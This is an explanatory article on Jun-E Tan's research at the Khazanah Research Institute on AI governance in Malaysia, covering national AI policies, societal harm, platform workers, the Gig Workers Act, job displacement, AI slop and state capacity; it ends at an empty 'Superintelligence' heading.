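# Jun-E Tan's analysis of AI governance and policy in Malaysia

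## Jun-E Tan, her institute and Malaysia's AI policies

Jun-E Tan is a senior research associate at the Khazanah Research Institute (KRI), a policy research body in Kuala Lumpur. She studies AI governance, the laws, standards, guidelines and public bodies that a country uses to guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of her recent work concerns Malaysia, which had no law specific to AI when she wrote it. She argues that AI can harm a society's relationships and institutions as well as individuals, and that Malaysia's public bodies were poorly prepared for it. She and her colleagues have recommended soft rules for now and perhaps tighter law later. The government has since moved towards such a law, opening a public consultation on an AI Governance Bill in July 2026.

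According to her Khazanah Research Institute (KRI) staff profile, *Jun-E Tan*, Tan holds a bachelor's degree in information systems engineering from Universiti Tunku Abdul Rahman, a master's in public policy from the University of Malaya and a doctorate in communication from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Before joining KRI, she worked as an independent researcher for EngageMedia and others. EngageMedia ran an AI project that aimed to alert civil society in Southeast Asia to the technology's effects on human rights and democracy. In *Why AI alone cannot 'cure' societal problems*, a video made for that project, Tan urged civil society groups to get involved when their governments buy AI, whether from American or Chinese suppliers. EngageMedia also published her 2021 report on the governance of AI in Southeast Asia.

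In her essay *Imagining the AI We Want*, Tan (2020) examined "AI constitutionalism", the efforts of various groups to write down the values that should guide AI. She found that these efforts relied on ethics codes that had no legal force, were too narrow and technical, and overlooked systemic and structural problems.

### The institute and its publications

Khazanah Nasional, Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund (a state investment fund), set up KRI as a non-profit think tank in February 2014 and still supports it. *The Khazanah Report 2025* describes the fund as a hub that supplies long-term capital to several "independent, expert-led" bodies, including KRI. KRI's *About Us* claims "complete analytical independence" and says that government and opposition parties both cite its research. Both descriptions come from interested parties, and KRI assesses government policy with backing from a fund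 that, according to the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Khazanah Nasional Berhad*, began in 1994 as custodian of the government's commercial assets. However, KRI's AI work is not deferential to the government, as Tan and her colleagues identify limited state capacity as one of the main problems.

How much weight a KRI publication deserves depends partly on its type. "Reports" are peer-reviewed and include policy recommendations. "Discussion Papers" are also peer-reviewed, but present early findings on which KRI wants comment. "Views" are short articles in which individual researchers give their own reading of a topic, and KRI states that its commentaries do not represent its official position. Several of Tan's best-known statements on AI, including her account of societal harm and her summary of the Malaysian debate in 2024, come from Views articles, so they express her own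 views rather than the institute's.

Her main KRI writing on AI and related technology since 2023 is as follows.

- April 2023: Gong and Tan's *Digital Governance* (2023), a Views article with her KRI colleague Rachel Gong, built on their submissions to a United Nations consultation on digital rules.
- November 2023: Tan's *Visualising Societal Harms of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Views article under her name alone. An earlier version had appeared in October as LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023).
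- August 2024: *Algorithmic Management and Societal Relations*, a Discussion Paper on platform workers in Southeast Asia. KRI's catalogue shows only Tan's name, but their colleague Khoo (2024), in *Data relationality*, cites it as a joint work with Gong.
- November 2024: Tan's *Navigating Malaysia's AI Future* (2024), a Views article of her own on the 2024 roundtable, a meeting of AI policy stakeholders that KRI held in Kuala Lumpur on 27 August that year.
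- January 2025: Tan, Gong and colleagues' *AI Governance in Malaysia* (2025), the 2025 report, with Khoo Wei Yang and Nik Syafiah Anis Nik Sharifulden as the other two authors.
- February and March 2025: *Finding the Right Balance*, a short article with Nik Syafiah on the report's argument, which Malay Mail (2025) ran first and KRI then published among its Views.
- October and November 2025: *AI Slop*, three Views articles on the flood of low-quality content that people produce with AI.
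- August 2026: Tan, Bor and Kuhaneetha Bai's *Hook, Line and Sinker* (2026), a Discussion Paper on online financial scams.

The scam paper is Tan's only 2026 publication in Khazanah Research Institute's *AI, Automation & Work*, a catalogue that runs to the end of September. It covers more than AI, but its approach is similar to that of her earlier work. Malaysians lost RM2.77 billion to online scams in 2025, according to the Home Ministry. Tan and her co-authors divided a typical scam into seven stages, from groundwork to cashing out, and compared Malaysia's existing rules and programmes against each. They found plenty of regulation, with most of the gaps around new technology, and too much reliance on literacy campaigns and individual caution. They want banks, telecommunications companies and online services to take more responsibility, and they call for forward-looking laws where technology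 has outpaced existing ones. Her colleagues wrote KRI's other AI articles of 2026, which cover work, education and job losses. Tan took part in a June 2026 roundtable on governing emerging technologies in Malaysia, according to Khazanah Research Institute's *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026), but the catalogue contains no paper by her on the AI Governance Bill.

### The National AI Roadmap

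Two policies form the background to the 2025 report. The first is the National AI Roadmap, a plan for 2021 to 2025 that the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) drew up with Universiti Teknologi Malaysia and the technology industry association PIKOM.

MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025* (2021) is mainly an economic plan. Its goal is a self-sustaining "AI innovation ecosystem" that would help make Malaysia a high-technology, high-income country, with government, universities, industry and society working together. Using McKinsey data, the ministry estimated that AI could add 1.2 percentage points to a baseline of 4.4% annual growth. This would raise the growth rate by about 27%, which the ministry rounded up to 30% and adopted as its minimum target. It grouped 22 initiatives under six strategies: governance, research, digital infrastructure,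 talent, public awareness and adoption, and the innovation ecosystem.

Governance came first in that list, and little of it was in place. In a survey for the Roadmap, to which 173 organisations gave valid answers, 58% of respondents had not begun to establish regulations and ethical frameworks for using AI, and only about 10% had fully done so. Nearly half had no task force or committee for AI. The sample was small and leaned towards companies and government bodies, so the percentages may not hold for the country as a whole. The ministry also said that Malaysia had no central structure for coordinating AI governance, and that agencies planned and carried out most AI activities "in silo", wasting money and staff.

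MOSTI's remedy was an AI Coordination and Implementation Unit, a lean "apex government body" that would arbitrate all AI issues in the country and answer directly to the science minister. It would first set up a foresight committee to scan for new technologies and advise on policy. Temporary committees on matters such as research or ethics and law would follow as needed. The ministry also planned a review of existing laws, a risk management system, a code of AI ethics, cybersecurity rules for government AI projects and guidelines for sharing data between agencies. According to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)* (2026), the unit would help monitor the whole plan, alongside performance indicators and yearly economic assessments.

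The Roadmap came out late. Asia Society dates the drafting to between December 2020 and March 2021. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MOSTI National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025* dates the adoption to 1 December 2021, whereas the official timeline in the National AI Office's *About NAIO* puts the Roadmap in August 2022. The two dates probably mark the ministry's adoption and the public launch. By August 2022, more than a year and a half of the five-year plan had passed, and the first phase (2021 and 2022), which the ministry had reserved for the foundations of governance, was almost over.

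Three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Charting a cohesive national strategy for AI* (2024), an article carried by Malaysia's investment agency, MIDA, concluded that the Roadmap needed updating because of generative AI. The replacement, a National AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2030, arrived only after the Roadmap had expired.

### The National Guidelines

The ethics code became the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics, which MOSTI launched on 20 September 2024. They rest on seven principles that the ministry had already set out in the Roadmap, where it explained them roughly like this:

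- Fairness: an AI system that advises on treatment, loans or jobs should make the same recommendation to people in similar circumstances.
- Reliability, safety and control: it should work consistently, also in conditions its makers did not expect.
- Privacy and security: it should comply with privacy law and protect personal data from theft and misuse.
- Inclusiveness: it should serve a broad range of people, including those with disabilities and other minorities.
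- Transparency: organisations should be open about what they do with people's data.
- Accountability: those who design and deploy a system should answer for how it operates.
- Pursuit of human benefits and happiness: AI is a tool, and its purpose should be human well-being.

The ministry wrote the Guidelines for three audiences: the public as end users, policymakers, and the developers and providers of AI. The Guidelines include consumer protection principles for the public. An academic summary, *National guidelines on AI governance and ethics*, reports that policymakers are to build a human-centred framework, while developers are to uphold ethical standards, ensure fairness and share data. Mohd Sharef, in *Advancing with AI at the fore*, a survey of Malaysian science policy, also mentions a set of dos and don'ts for adopting AI.

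The science minister presented the Guidelines as voluntary guidance for industry while the government worked on laws, according to *National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics Launched*, a note by the law firm Skrine. Another firm, Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), describes them as non-binding principles that developers and deployers may adopt alongside existing law. A company that ignores the fairness principle therefore faces legal consequences only if the same conduct breaches another statute, such as one on data protection. At the launch, the deputy prime minister, Fadillah Yusof, nevertheless called the Guidelines a code of ethics serving "as a regulatory measure", according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia launches national guidlines on AI governance, ethnics*. That description is accurate only if regulation is defined very broadly.

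The government later added a practical handbook, but it has no more legal force. The National AI Office's *Practical Guide* applies the seven principles to the stages of an AI system's life. At the data collection stage, for example, fairness means checking that a data set is representative; at the modelling stage, it means choosing algorithms that do not perpetuate existing bias. The office calls the handbook a general guide, keeps the definitions deliberately broad and leaves organisations to work out how they apply.

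### Who handled AI before the National AI Office

Until the government launched the National AI Office (NAIO) in December 2024, no single ministry held the AI portfolio, though MOSTI came closest. Besides the Roadmap and the Guidelines, it ran a National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee to coordinate and monitor the Roadmap. International Business Times reported that MOSTI was also looking into the need for an AI Act while it drafted the ethics code. Mohd Sharef and MOSTI together describe the parts of AI policy that other bodies handled.

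| Body | AI tasks up to 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation | Roadmap, National Guidelines, coordinating committee, funding and test schemes for new technology |
| Department of Standards | Technical committee on AI standards, participation in international standard-setting |
| Ministry of Digital | Data exchange between government agencies; host ministry of the new NAIO |
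| Ministry of Economy | Central database of socio-economic data; a research centre on new industrial technology |
| Ministry of Higher Education, with the Malaysian Qualifications Agency | Advice and guidelines on generative AI in universities |
| Public-sector modernisation unit (MAMPU) | In the Roadmap's plan: cybersecurity in government AI projects, data-sharing rules |
| Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation | In the Roadmap's plan: the AI ethics code, part of the work on data sharing |

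The last row shows that the plan was only loosely binding. The Roadmap assigned the ethics code to the Digital Economy Corporation, a government agency, but MOSTI issued the Guidelines. Responsibility for data was even more divided. Three bodies shared the planned rules on government data, and a fourth, the Ministry of Economy, was building the central database.

### How Tan and her colleagues judged these policies

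Tan reported in November 2024 that participants at the roundtable generally agreed that the government's many AI initiatives mostly ran in silos, so agencies duplicated work and wasted limited resources. MOSTI had described the same problem in almost the same words in 2021, and the Roadmap, three years into its term when Tan wrote, was meant to fix it. She noted that the Roadmap was about to expire and suggested that a central AI agency could refine the national strategy and build on what was already there.

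In the same article, Tan concluded that conversations in Malaysia "have moved beyond ethical principles" to regulatory frameworks and practical action. MOSTI had launched its seven principles only ten weeks earlier, so on her reading, the people who follow AI policy were already discussing the next step when the Guidelines came out. The evidence is thin, since the article draws on one meeting and the early findings of KRI's study, and Tan cautioned that the people polled at the meeting were not a representative sample. "Regulatory frameworks" also need not mean legislation. For the roundtable, KRI had defined regulation as any means "to intentionally influence and/or constrain" behaviour, which includes voluntary standards as well as statutes.

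The 2025 report is more favourable to the government. Tan and her three co-authors credit Malaysia with "notable progress", citing the national guidelines and NAIO as examples, but list poor coordination, limited state capacity and complicated regulatory frameworks among the remaining challenges. The Star's *KRI calls for collaboration both locally and globally for AI frameworks* (2025) also highlighted coordination of what already exists.

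That credit is slightly at odds with Tan's earlier writing. In 2023 Gong and Tan judged that industry self-regulation and ethical frameworks were "unlikely to work", and pointed to Microsoft and Twitter, which had dismantled their ethics teams during mass layoffs. The Guidelines come from a ministry rather than a company, but they depend on the same goodwill, and a firm that drops its ethics team under financial pressure can drop the seven principles too. The two positions are compatible if the Guidelines are a stopgap, as the science minister described them, but the 2023 objection applies in full if no binding law follows.

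## Harm to social relations and to workers

In 2020 Tan criticised AI ethics codes for overlooking systemic and structural problems. She set out what makes a problem societal in a talk at the Malaysia Futures Forum on 1 June 2023, and then in her article on visualising societal harm. She starts from a classification by the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who defines harm as "a wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest" and distinguishes three levels of harm.

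- Individual harm affects an identifiable person, such as someone who faces a wrongful prosecution because a facial recognition system is biased.
- Collective harm affects people who share a characteristic, such as skin colour or browsing habits. It is the sum of the harms to the members of the group.
- Societal harm goes beyond both, for instance when AI damages the democratic process, erodes the rule of law or worsens inequality.

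Smuha objects that data protection law, and legal procedure generally, mostly rely on an injured individual to take action. She looks to environmental law for alternatives, such as public impact assessments and monitoring, which do not depend on one victim proving a case. Tan agrees, but finds the line between collective and societal harm unclear. If AI makes a country more unequal, for example, many people lose something, and it is not obvious why that is more than a very large collective harm.

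To distinguish societal harm from other harms, Tan draws on the legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky, who holds that relationships make people what they are. These include ties with family, teachers and employers, as well as structures such as class and gender. Nedelsky sees even autonomy as something people develop through good relationships, including their relationship with the state, rather than as independence from others. Tan concludes that societal harm is harm to these relationships.

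Tan's diagram shows the same network of people three times, with each person as a dot and each tie as a line. In the first picture, one dot is orange to mark a harmed person. In the second, whole groups of dots are orange. In the third, red dashed lines mark damaged ties, including some between people AI has not directly harmed.

Suppose, for example, that Aminah and Ben are neighbours on a residents' committee, and the council wants to build a flood barrier. Aminah's social media feed shows her mostly accurate posts about the homes it would protect, while Ben's shows him mostly accurate posts about its cost. Each comes to think the other is ignorant or dishonest, they stop speaking, and the committee stops meeting. Nobody has lied to them, taken their money or leaked their data, so neither has suffered a direct individual harm or has anything to sue over. But the residents can no longer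 make decisions together, and a neighbour who never goes online may suffer for it in the next flood.

### Measuring a damaged tie

Aminah and Ben have each lost a friend, which is arguably an individual harm. Tan can accept this, since she expects societal harms to have "downstream effects on individuals". Her claim is then about where the damage starts and where a regulator should look. That is enough to support her argument that governments should watch for harms no individual will report, though this argument is hard to reconcile with voluntary rules.

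A more serious difficulty is that a change to a relationship is not always harmful. If an app helps someone leave a bad employer, the diagram would also show a broken line. Smuha's definition deals with this by using the word "wrongful", but Tan offers no test of her own. Nedelsky's account of autonomy suggests asking whether a relationship still helps the people in it run their own lives, but Tan does not develop this idea. The diagram also suits some societal harms better than others. A loss of trust between neighbours is much easier to draw as a broken line than a weakened court is.

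Tan does not propose a way to measure social ties. Researchers can ask people how far they trust their neighbours or how warmly they feel towards political opponents, and can use records of contact to see whether people still talk to each other. Attributing a change to AI is harder, because politicians, newspapers and family quarrels affect the same relationships. Researchers would need to compare similar people with and without a given system, or alter some people's feeds and follow their relationships over time.

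Tan's main example of harm to social relations is political advertising on climate issues in Europe. Researchers at Persuasion Lab found that these ads disproportionately reached younger users, with a "marked decrease" in reach among older people. Tan infers that automated targeting exposes different parts of society to different perceived realities, and that this "presumably affects social ties". The example illustrates how such harm could arise, but the data show only unequal exposure. They do not show that young and old came to believe different things, or that they became more hostile to each other as a result.

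She also mentions the genocide in Myanmar, which observers have linked to the spread of hate speech on Facebook. Individuals and a group also suffered terrible direct harm there, so the case does not show damage to social ties in isolation.

### App-based drivers in Southeast Asia

Work is a better test case, because labour law already sets out what employers and workers owe each other. *The Plight of Platform Workers Under Algorithmic Management in Southeast Asia* (Tan and Gong, 2024) examines ride-hailing drivers and delivery riders. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published the study in April 2024, and KRI published a peer-reviewed version, *Algorithmic Management and Societal Relations*, that August. The research uses secondary evidence from academic studies, surveys, market data and news reports across the region.

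These drivers work under algorithmic management, the use of software to plan, assign, monitor and control people's work. The Grab app, for example, matches drivers with passengers, sets the fare and monitors the length of each journey. Other researchers had already documented the individual harms of low pay, long hours and unsafe driving. Tan and Gong studied the relationships around the driver instead, and made three findings.

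The first is isolation. Passengers return to the app rather than to a particular driver, so drivers struggle to build up regular customers, and the app gives them little contact with managers or colleagues. Drivers have responded by organising. One researcher estimated in early 2020 that greater Jakarta had more than 5,000 driver communities of 10 to 100 members each, which helped after accidents, raised money and went on weekend trips. Tan and Gong interpret these groups as compensating for the isolation the software causes. The groups could equally suggest that the isolation is limited, at least where drivers wait for orders at shared base camps. The study does not compare drivers' ties before and after the apps arrived, which would be needed to settle the question.

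The second is the loss of the duties between employer and worker. Platforms call drivers "partners", which lets them avoid providing minimum wages, paid leave and notice of dismissal. In Malaysia, drivers who were not employees also could not form unions. But Tan and Gong concede that much work in Southeast Asia was already informal, so many drivers had no such protections to lose. Some researchers argue that the platform Gojek made it easier for motorcycle taxi drivers in Indonesia to organise, because they now had a "pseudo-employer" to bargain with. Tan and Gong also do not think that making every driver an employee would solve the problem, as some work part-time or prefer flexible hours.

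The third is the power that platforms gain from unequal information. A platform has data on the whole market, while drivers see only what the app shows them. Drivers complain that jobs arrive more slowly when they are about to reach a bonus target, but they cannot check this, and the study does not establish whether it is true. Challenging a platform's decision is also difficult. One Malaysian driver spent more than two and a half years in litigation to get her account back. Market concentration makes it harder for drivers to leave. In a 2021 consumer survey, 94% of Malaysian respondents named Grab as their preferred ride-hailing app.

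Tan and Gong admit that it is hard to tell how much of this is due to algorithms and how much to business decisions. Early on, platforms subsidised fares and paid drivers well to win market share. Once they had plenty of drivers and came under pressure to make a profit, they raised commissions and cut incentives. A company with human dispatchers could have done the same. The evidence is strongest for the third finding, since opaque software plainly makes decisions harder to understand or contest.

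They advise focusing more on governing technologies and platforms than on governing workers. Southeast Asian rules mostly dealt with driver registration, vehicle standards and social security, which they consider necessary but insufficient. They point to China, where platforms have had to register certain algorithms since 2022. Food delivery companies there then reported giving riders more time per order, which is encouraging, though the evidence comes from the companies' own reports. They also suggest following the European Union's Digital Markets Act in placing stricter duties on the largest platforms, so that smaller ones have room to grow. They want governments to consult workers and support their organisations.

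### The Gig Workers Act

Malaysia has since passed the Gig Workers Act, which Parliament approved in September 2025 and which came into force on 31 March 2026. It covers about 1.64 million people, according to Bernama's *ACT 872 PROVIDES GREATER PROTECTION TO 1.64 MILLION GIG WORKERS* (2026). The most detailed assessment is Cheng and Chau's *Malaysia’s Gig Workers Act* (2026), a paper for the Malaysian think tank ISIS. They call the Act an important first step with significant gaps.

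| Tan and Gong's finding | What the Act provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of drivers | Right to form and join gig workers' associations; worker representatives on a consultative council | Collective bargaining |
| Vacuum of duties | Defined service agreements, safety duties, compulsory registration for injury insurance, a tribunal | Insurance contributions from platforms; limits on working hours |
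| Power through unequal information | Notice of automated systems; a right to non-automated review | Disclosure of criteria and their weights; specific limits on worker data |

Clause 8(2) of the *Gig Workers Bill 2025* (2025) requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor or evaluate them, and about the consequences. Platforms must also tell workers about the systems that assign work and decide working conditions, and provide a "non-automated review mechanism" for both kinds of system.

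As Cheng and Chau point out, a platform can comply without explaining much. A driver might learn that software scores her and that a low score means fewer jobs, but not that refusing two rides in an hour lowers the score. In Malta, delivery platforms must disclose the main parameters and their relative importance. The Malaysian Act also sets no time limit for the review, does not say who must carry it out, and does not make clear whether the reviewer can overturn the software's decision. Platforms have no duty to test their systems for bias. ISIS Malaysia's *The future of gig work in Malaysia* suggests first defining the "significant decisions" that need human review, such as pay-setting, deactivation and moving a worker down the ranking.

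The Act gives drivers a clearer way to challenge deactivation than the courts do, but they can lose income in the process. A platform may suspend a worker for up to 14 days while it holds an inquiry. If it finds no grounds, it owes her only half her average daily earnings for that time. If it decides against her, it must explain why in writing, and she can go to a government conciliator and then to the tribunal, whose awards are binding.

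The Act therefore follows Tan and Gong's advice only in part. It puts legal duties on platforms, which the older rules on drivers and vehicles largely did not. It also fills much of the vacuum they described, by giving gig workers a legal status of their own without making them employees. But its algorithm rules give individuals rights to information and review, so each driver has to notice a problem and pursue it. Tan had criticised this kind of reliance on individual redress in 2023. Malaysia has not copied China's algorithm register, and the duties in clause 8(2) are the same for a start-up as for Grab. The consultative council, which can recommend minimum standards to the minister, could still tighten the rules.

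### Displacement and retraining

In the 2025 report, Tan and colleagues also consider workers whose jobs AI might change or eliminate. Two of her co-authors, Gong and Khoo (2025), explain in *What AI Risks Concern Malaysia?* that firms that automate routine tasks may lay people off or stop hiring, which could raise unemployment or lower wages and, over time, cause social unrest. Gong and Khoo class this as an unintended structural harm, which occurs on a broad social scale.

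The stakeholders whom KRI consulted wanted training and retraining to help workers adjust. The four authors argue that whether skilled workers find suitable jobs also depends on policies that help important industries grow locally, and that labour and industrial policy can damage each other if they are not aligned. *Clarity on AI’s impact crucial for governance framework* (The Edge Malaysia, 2025) reproduces this passage. For example, a country that trains chip designers while its factories only assemble chips will produce frustrated graduates. Malaysia already has a mismatch of this kind. According to TalentCorp's *Impact Study of Artificial Intelligence, Digital, and Green Economy* (2024), 36.3% of employees with tertiary education were in jobs below their skill level.

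TalentCorp, a government agency, is also the source of the official estimate of jobs affected. The human resources minister, R. Ramanan, gave parliament the latest figure, 697,000, in June 2026. People Matters' *Malaysia faces AI-driven workforce shift as 697,000 jobs at risk without upskilling* (2026) quotes him as saying that these jobs would be "highly affected by AI, digitalisation and the green economy" if workers did not upskill within three to five years. The figure covers three trends together and assumes workers do not upskill, so it is not a forecast of jobs that AI will destroy. It also does not subtract any new jobs.

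In the 2024 volume of the study, a "highly affected" role was one at risk of disappearing or merging with another, so that whoever held it would need to retrain and move to a related role. TalentCorp examined ten sectors with 3.5 million skilled and semi-skilled workers and found about 620,000 of them, or 18%, in such roles. Adding roles that would survive but require new skills brought the total to 1.8 million, or 53%. TalentCorp based the ratings on interviews, industry workshops, surveys and existing research, so they are informed judgements about tasks rather than observations of layoffs. The number of workers in highly affected roles probably rose to 697,000 because TalentCorp extended the study to more sectors, as it had announced, so the increase need not mean that the danger has grown.

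Other evidence is mixed. *AI impact on jobs in M'sia depends on adoption, reskilling* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that a study by the World Bank and ISIS found about 45% of workers in jobs with moderate or high exposure to generative AI, but the bank stressed that exposure does not automatically lead to job losses. A total of 42,807 Malaysians lost their jobs between January and 12 June 2026. *Minister says AI not primary reason for job losses* (Morden, 2026) reports that Ramanan attributed this mostly to business closures, voluntary separation schemes and workforce reductions rather than AI. These categories do not rule out AI as a cause, since a firm that replaces staff with software would also report a workforce reduction.

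Layoff figures also exclude people whom firms never hire. In AsiaOne's *Fresh grads, no experience, no job* (2026), graduates say that AI is making first jobs harder to get, even with unemployment at 2.9%. One had applied to more than 100 companies. The youth unemployment rate does not yet support their claim. It was 10.2% in April 2026, slightly below the 11% that TalentCorp gave in 2024. But the rate covers everyone aged 15 to 24, so it might not reflect a change among graduates.

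The government's answer is mainly training. Ramanan said that the concern was workers being left behind "because they refuse to learn and adapt", according to The Star's *AI already reshaping workplaces, says Ramanan* (2026). His remark puts the responsibility on individual workers, whereas the 2025 report also covers whether suitable jobs will exist. The training is also small in scale. Malaysia's accredited training system certified more than 26,500 people in the first five months of 2026. At that rate, it would take about eleven years to certify 697,000, even if every place went to someone in an affected job. Other schemes add to the total, but the gap is large for a problem that TalentCorp expects within three to five years.

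### AI slop and public trust

In late 2025 Tan returned to the subject of her 2023 article, this time with generative AI as the cause. *AI Slop I* (Tan, 2025) describes AI slop as low-quality AI-generated content that looks convincing at first glance. Unlike disinformation, it need not be intended to deceive, and many of its makers just want to make money. One entrepreneur boasted that his agency had copied the structure of a rival's website, filled it with 1,800 AI-generated pages and diverted 3.6 million views in 18 months. Large platforms have conflicting incentives. Meta has launched a feed of AI-generated videos, while the music service Deezer said it would label AI-generated tracks and limit their reach.

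In *AI Slop III*, the last article of the series, Tan (2025) argues that there is a greater danger of people struggling to believe anything than of people believing false information. Democracy needs a shared set of facts to argue over. She expects that without one, people will fall back on their existing biases and group loyalties, and lose faith in journalism and elections. In the flood barrier example, Aminah and Ben would no longer trust even the council's figures.

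Tan cites researchers who tracked 50 elections in 2024 and found incidents involving generative AI in 80% of them. They logged 215 incidents and judged that AI had played a harmful role in 69%. As with climate advertising, this evidence shows that AI-generated content was common, but not that it reduced voters' trust. She also discusses science, where the number of papers published per year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while the rate of breakthroughs stayed flat or fell. She acknowledges that this problem is older than generative AI, but worries that large numbers of machine-written papers with subtle errors will overwhelm peer review. That is plausible whatever AI contributes to research. She adds that slop could also hurt AI companies, because models degrade when developers train them on AI-generated content.

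Tan briefly proposes guidelines or regulations on the use of AI, labels on AI-generated content, more money for detection, and campaigns to teach critical thinking and fact-checking. Labels help with honest producers, but people who run slop websites for profit have little reason to use them unless a platform or regulator can catch those who don't. Labelling therefore depends on detection, which Tan notes works less well outside the Global North, so Malaysia would need tools that work on its own languages and media.

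Literacy campaigns fit her argument least well. They rely on each reader to cope with a problem she describes as systemic, and she doubts that universities can keep leaving individual researchers responsible for using AI properly. She and her co-authors were more critical of such campaigns in their August 2026 paper on online scams.

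## Risks, readiness and the capacity of the state

Detecting AI slop, labelling it and teaching people to question it take money, trained staff and public bodies that work together. Tan and her three co-authors considered how far Malaysia has these in the 2025 report. KRI carried out more than 20 interviews with people involved in AI policy, according to Bernama's *KRI Suggests Govt Establish Central National AI Agency* (2024). It then presented its first findings to officials, company representatives, academics, civil society groups and independent experts at the 2024 roundtable.

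This is good evidence of what worries people who work on AI policy and where they run into trouble, but poor evidence of how often AI harms Malaysians or which danger is greatest. An official who has failed to get data from another ministry, for example, usually knows why. Tan made a similar point about the limits of what is known in a 2025 conference talk, covered in Sarawak Tribune's *Understanding AI's impact on our rights, daily lives*, when she said that many AI risks are speculative and "depend on what you think AI is". The roundtable was also not an independent check on the study, because KRI had presented its own findings and proposals to the participants. Officials also have a reason to report staff shortages when they are asking for larger budgets, though they may well be right about the shortages.

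### Three kinds of risk

The authors sorted the concerns they heard into three categories. The Edge Malaysia printed long passages of their explanation, and Gong and Khoo added everyday examples.

- **Being left behind.** This is the cost of not adopting AI, or of adopting it too slowly. Malaysians could miss out on higher productivity and better health care, traditional firms could lose customers to digitally competent ones, and exporters could lose to foreign competitors.
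- **Unsafe AI and unintended consequences.** Some of these harms are accidental, because a system departs from its intended goals. It may fail technically, as when a self-driving Uber car killed someone in the United States in 2018, or its makers may have designed it poorly, for example by training it on biased data. Others are structural, and can arise even when a system works as intended, because its use changes the labour market, the environment or the distribution of wealth.
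- **Malicious use.** This covers crimes such as fraud and cyberattacks, and also conduct that may be legal but is ethically dubious, such as some deepfakes. AI makes such attacks cheaper and lets people carry them out on a much larger scale.

Structural risk is the closest of these to Tan's idea of societal harm. The paper argues that AI changes "political and economic relationships" and how members of society interact. But its second category also contains faulty cars and biased image generators. These need very different remedies, because engineers can repair a car's object detection but cannot get the members of a residents' committee to speak to each other again.

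If slow adoption counts as a risk, a safety rule can reduce one AI risk while increasing another. The analysis traces the debate over regulation and innovation to this tension. The trade-off is real, but its size depends on the case. A hospital that waits six months for a properly tested diagnostic tool may lose very little, and may gain if the testing persuades its doctors to use the tool.

### How readiness changes the remedy

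The main distinction in the analysis is between risks that come from AI and a lack of readiness that makes them worse. Some of the concerns the authors heard were "not AI risks per se" but weaknesses in Malaysia's ability to cope with AI.

Scams, one of the harms Tan wants Malaysia to record, can involve both a risk from AI and a lack of readiness. Suppose a fraudster uses a video that Mrs Lim's son posted online to clone his voice, phones her in Ipoh and asks for RM20,000 to pay a hospital bill. The risk from AI is that a convincing imitation is cheap to make. The failures of readiness are that Mrs Lim does not know software can copy a voice, her bank does not know the phone company has received complaints about the caller's number, and the local police have nobody who can analyse the recording.

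Looking at readiness suggests remedies such as a channel for banks and phone companies to share warnings, trained investigators, and a public that knows to call back before paying. These would also help against human impersonators, so they would be worth funding even if criminals changed their methods. Looking only at the AI risk might instead lead to controls on voice-cloning software or heavier penalties for using it to deceive, but Malaysia has little control over software made abroad, and fraud is already a crime.

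However, describing a failure as a "lack of readiness" does not establish who is responsible for it. If Mrs Lim's bank could have delayed a suspicious payment and chose not to, it may have been negligent. Tan's 2026 paper on scams deals with this better because it puts more of the burden on companies.

The distinction also works less well for the risk of being left behind. A country without skilled workers, usable data or money for AI will fall behind for those reasons, so its lack of readiness causes the problem rather than merely aggravating it.

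The authors divide readiness into four parts:

- Governance means the rules and processes that guide people and organisations. Malaysia has a National Data Sharing Policy, but the authors found its governance structures "inconducive to information sharing" among the public and private sectors, which is the problem Mrs Lim's bank faces.
- Capabilities are the skills of the workforce and, in Gong and Khoo's version, the ability to govern AI as well as to use it.
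- Education covers what the public and businesses know. The authors describe public awareness of AI's risks and of privacy rights as low, and think most small businesses are probably unaware of the rules their AI products must meet.
- Resources pay for the other three.

*Introducing the AI Risk Series* (Tan, 2024) reports that Oxford Insights ranked Malaysia 23rd in the world for government AI readiness in 2023. Malaysia scored 68.71 out of 100, against an average of 43.69 for upper-middle-income countries. It scored highest on government (79.99) and lowest on the technology sector (54.13). This ranking seems to contradict the 2025 report's conclusion that state capacity is limited, probably because governments earn points on such an index for strategies and online services, whereas KRI's interviewees were describing what happens when agencies try to carry out a strategy.

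### Too few specialists, working separately

Jun-E Tan's analysis identifies five challenges for AI governance: poor coordination, limited state capacity, regulatory methods poorly suited to AI, the difficulty of balancing regulation with innovation, and factors outside Malaysia's control. The last challenge arises because AI depends on global supply chains and countries do not agree on how to define it.

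*Regulation required*, The Sun's summary of the report, mentions both a shortage of skilled professionals and a lack of frameworks that combine technical, legal and ethical questions. These are different problems. If a regulator checked a bank's loan software, an engineer might find that it rejects far more applicants from certain postcodes, a lawyer could say whether that is lawful, and someone would still have to decide whether it is acceptable. An agency staffed only by lawyers might never notice the pattern, but even an agency that employed all three people could fail if it had no procedure for combining their findings.

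In September 2024, KRI proposed training policymakers and civil servants "on both how to use and how to govern AI". Learning to govern AI is much harder. An official who learns to summarise documents with a chatbot saves time, but is no better able to examine a model used to assess loans. A government that measures its training by attendance could easily end up with many officials who can use AI and very few who can inspect it.

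Poor coordination worsens the shortage of AI specialists. If agencies each start their own AI projects, they compete for the same few specialists and then have them do similar work. Pooling those people would help, but a central body may take its staff from the ministries that understand health or finance. Coordination also cannot supply skills that no ministry has, such as the ability to audit a model.

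A central body also needs authority. MOSTI had planned an apex unit to coordinate AI in 2021, yet participants at the 2024 roundtable were still complaining about silos. Tan reports that they broadly supported a central agency and stressed strong leadership and a clear mandate, but that there was "considerable debate" about whether it should oversee regulation. This was the most important question about its design, because an agency with no power over other ministries could advise them but not stop two of them from building the same database. National coordination also has to include Malaysia's states. Sarawak, for example, has its own AI centre, and Tan told her audience there that national rules would have to take every state into account.

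### Superintelligence

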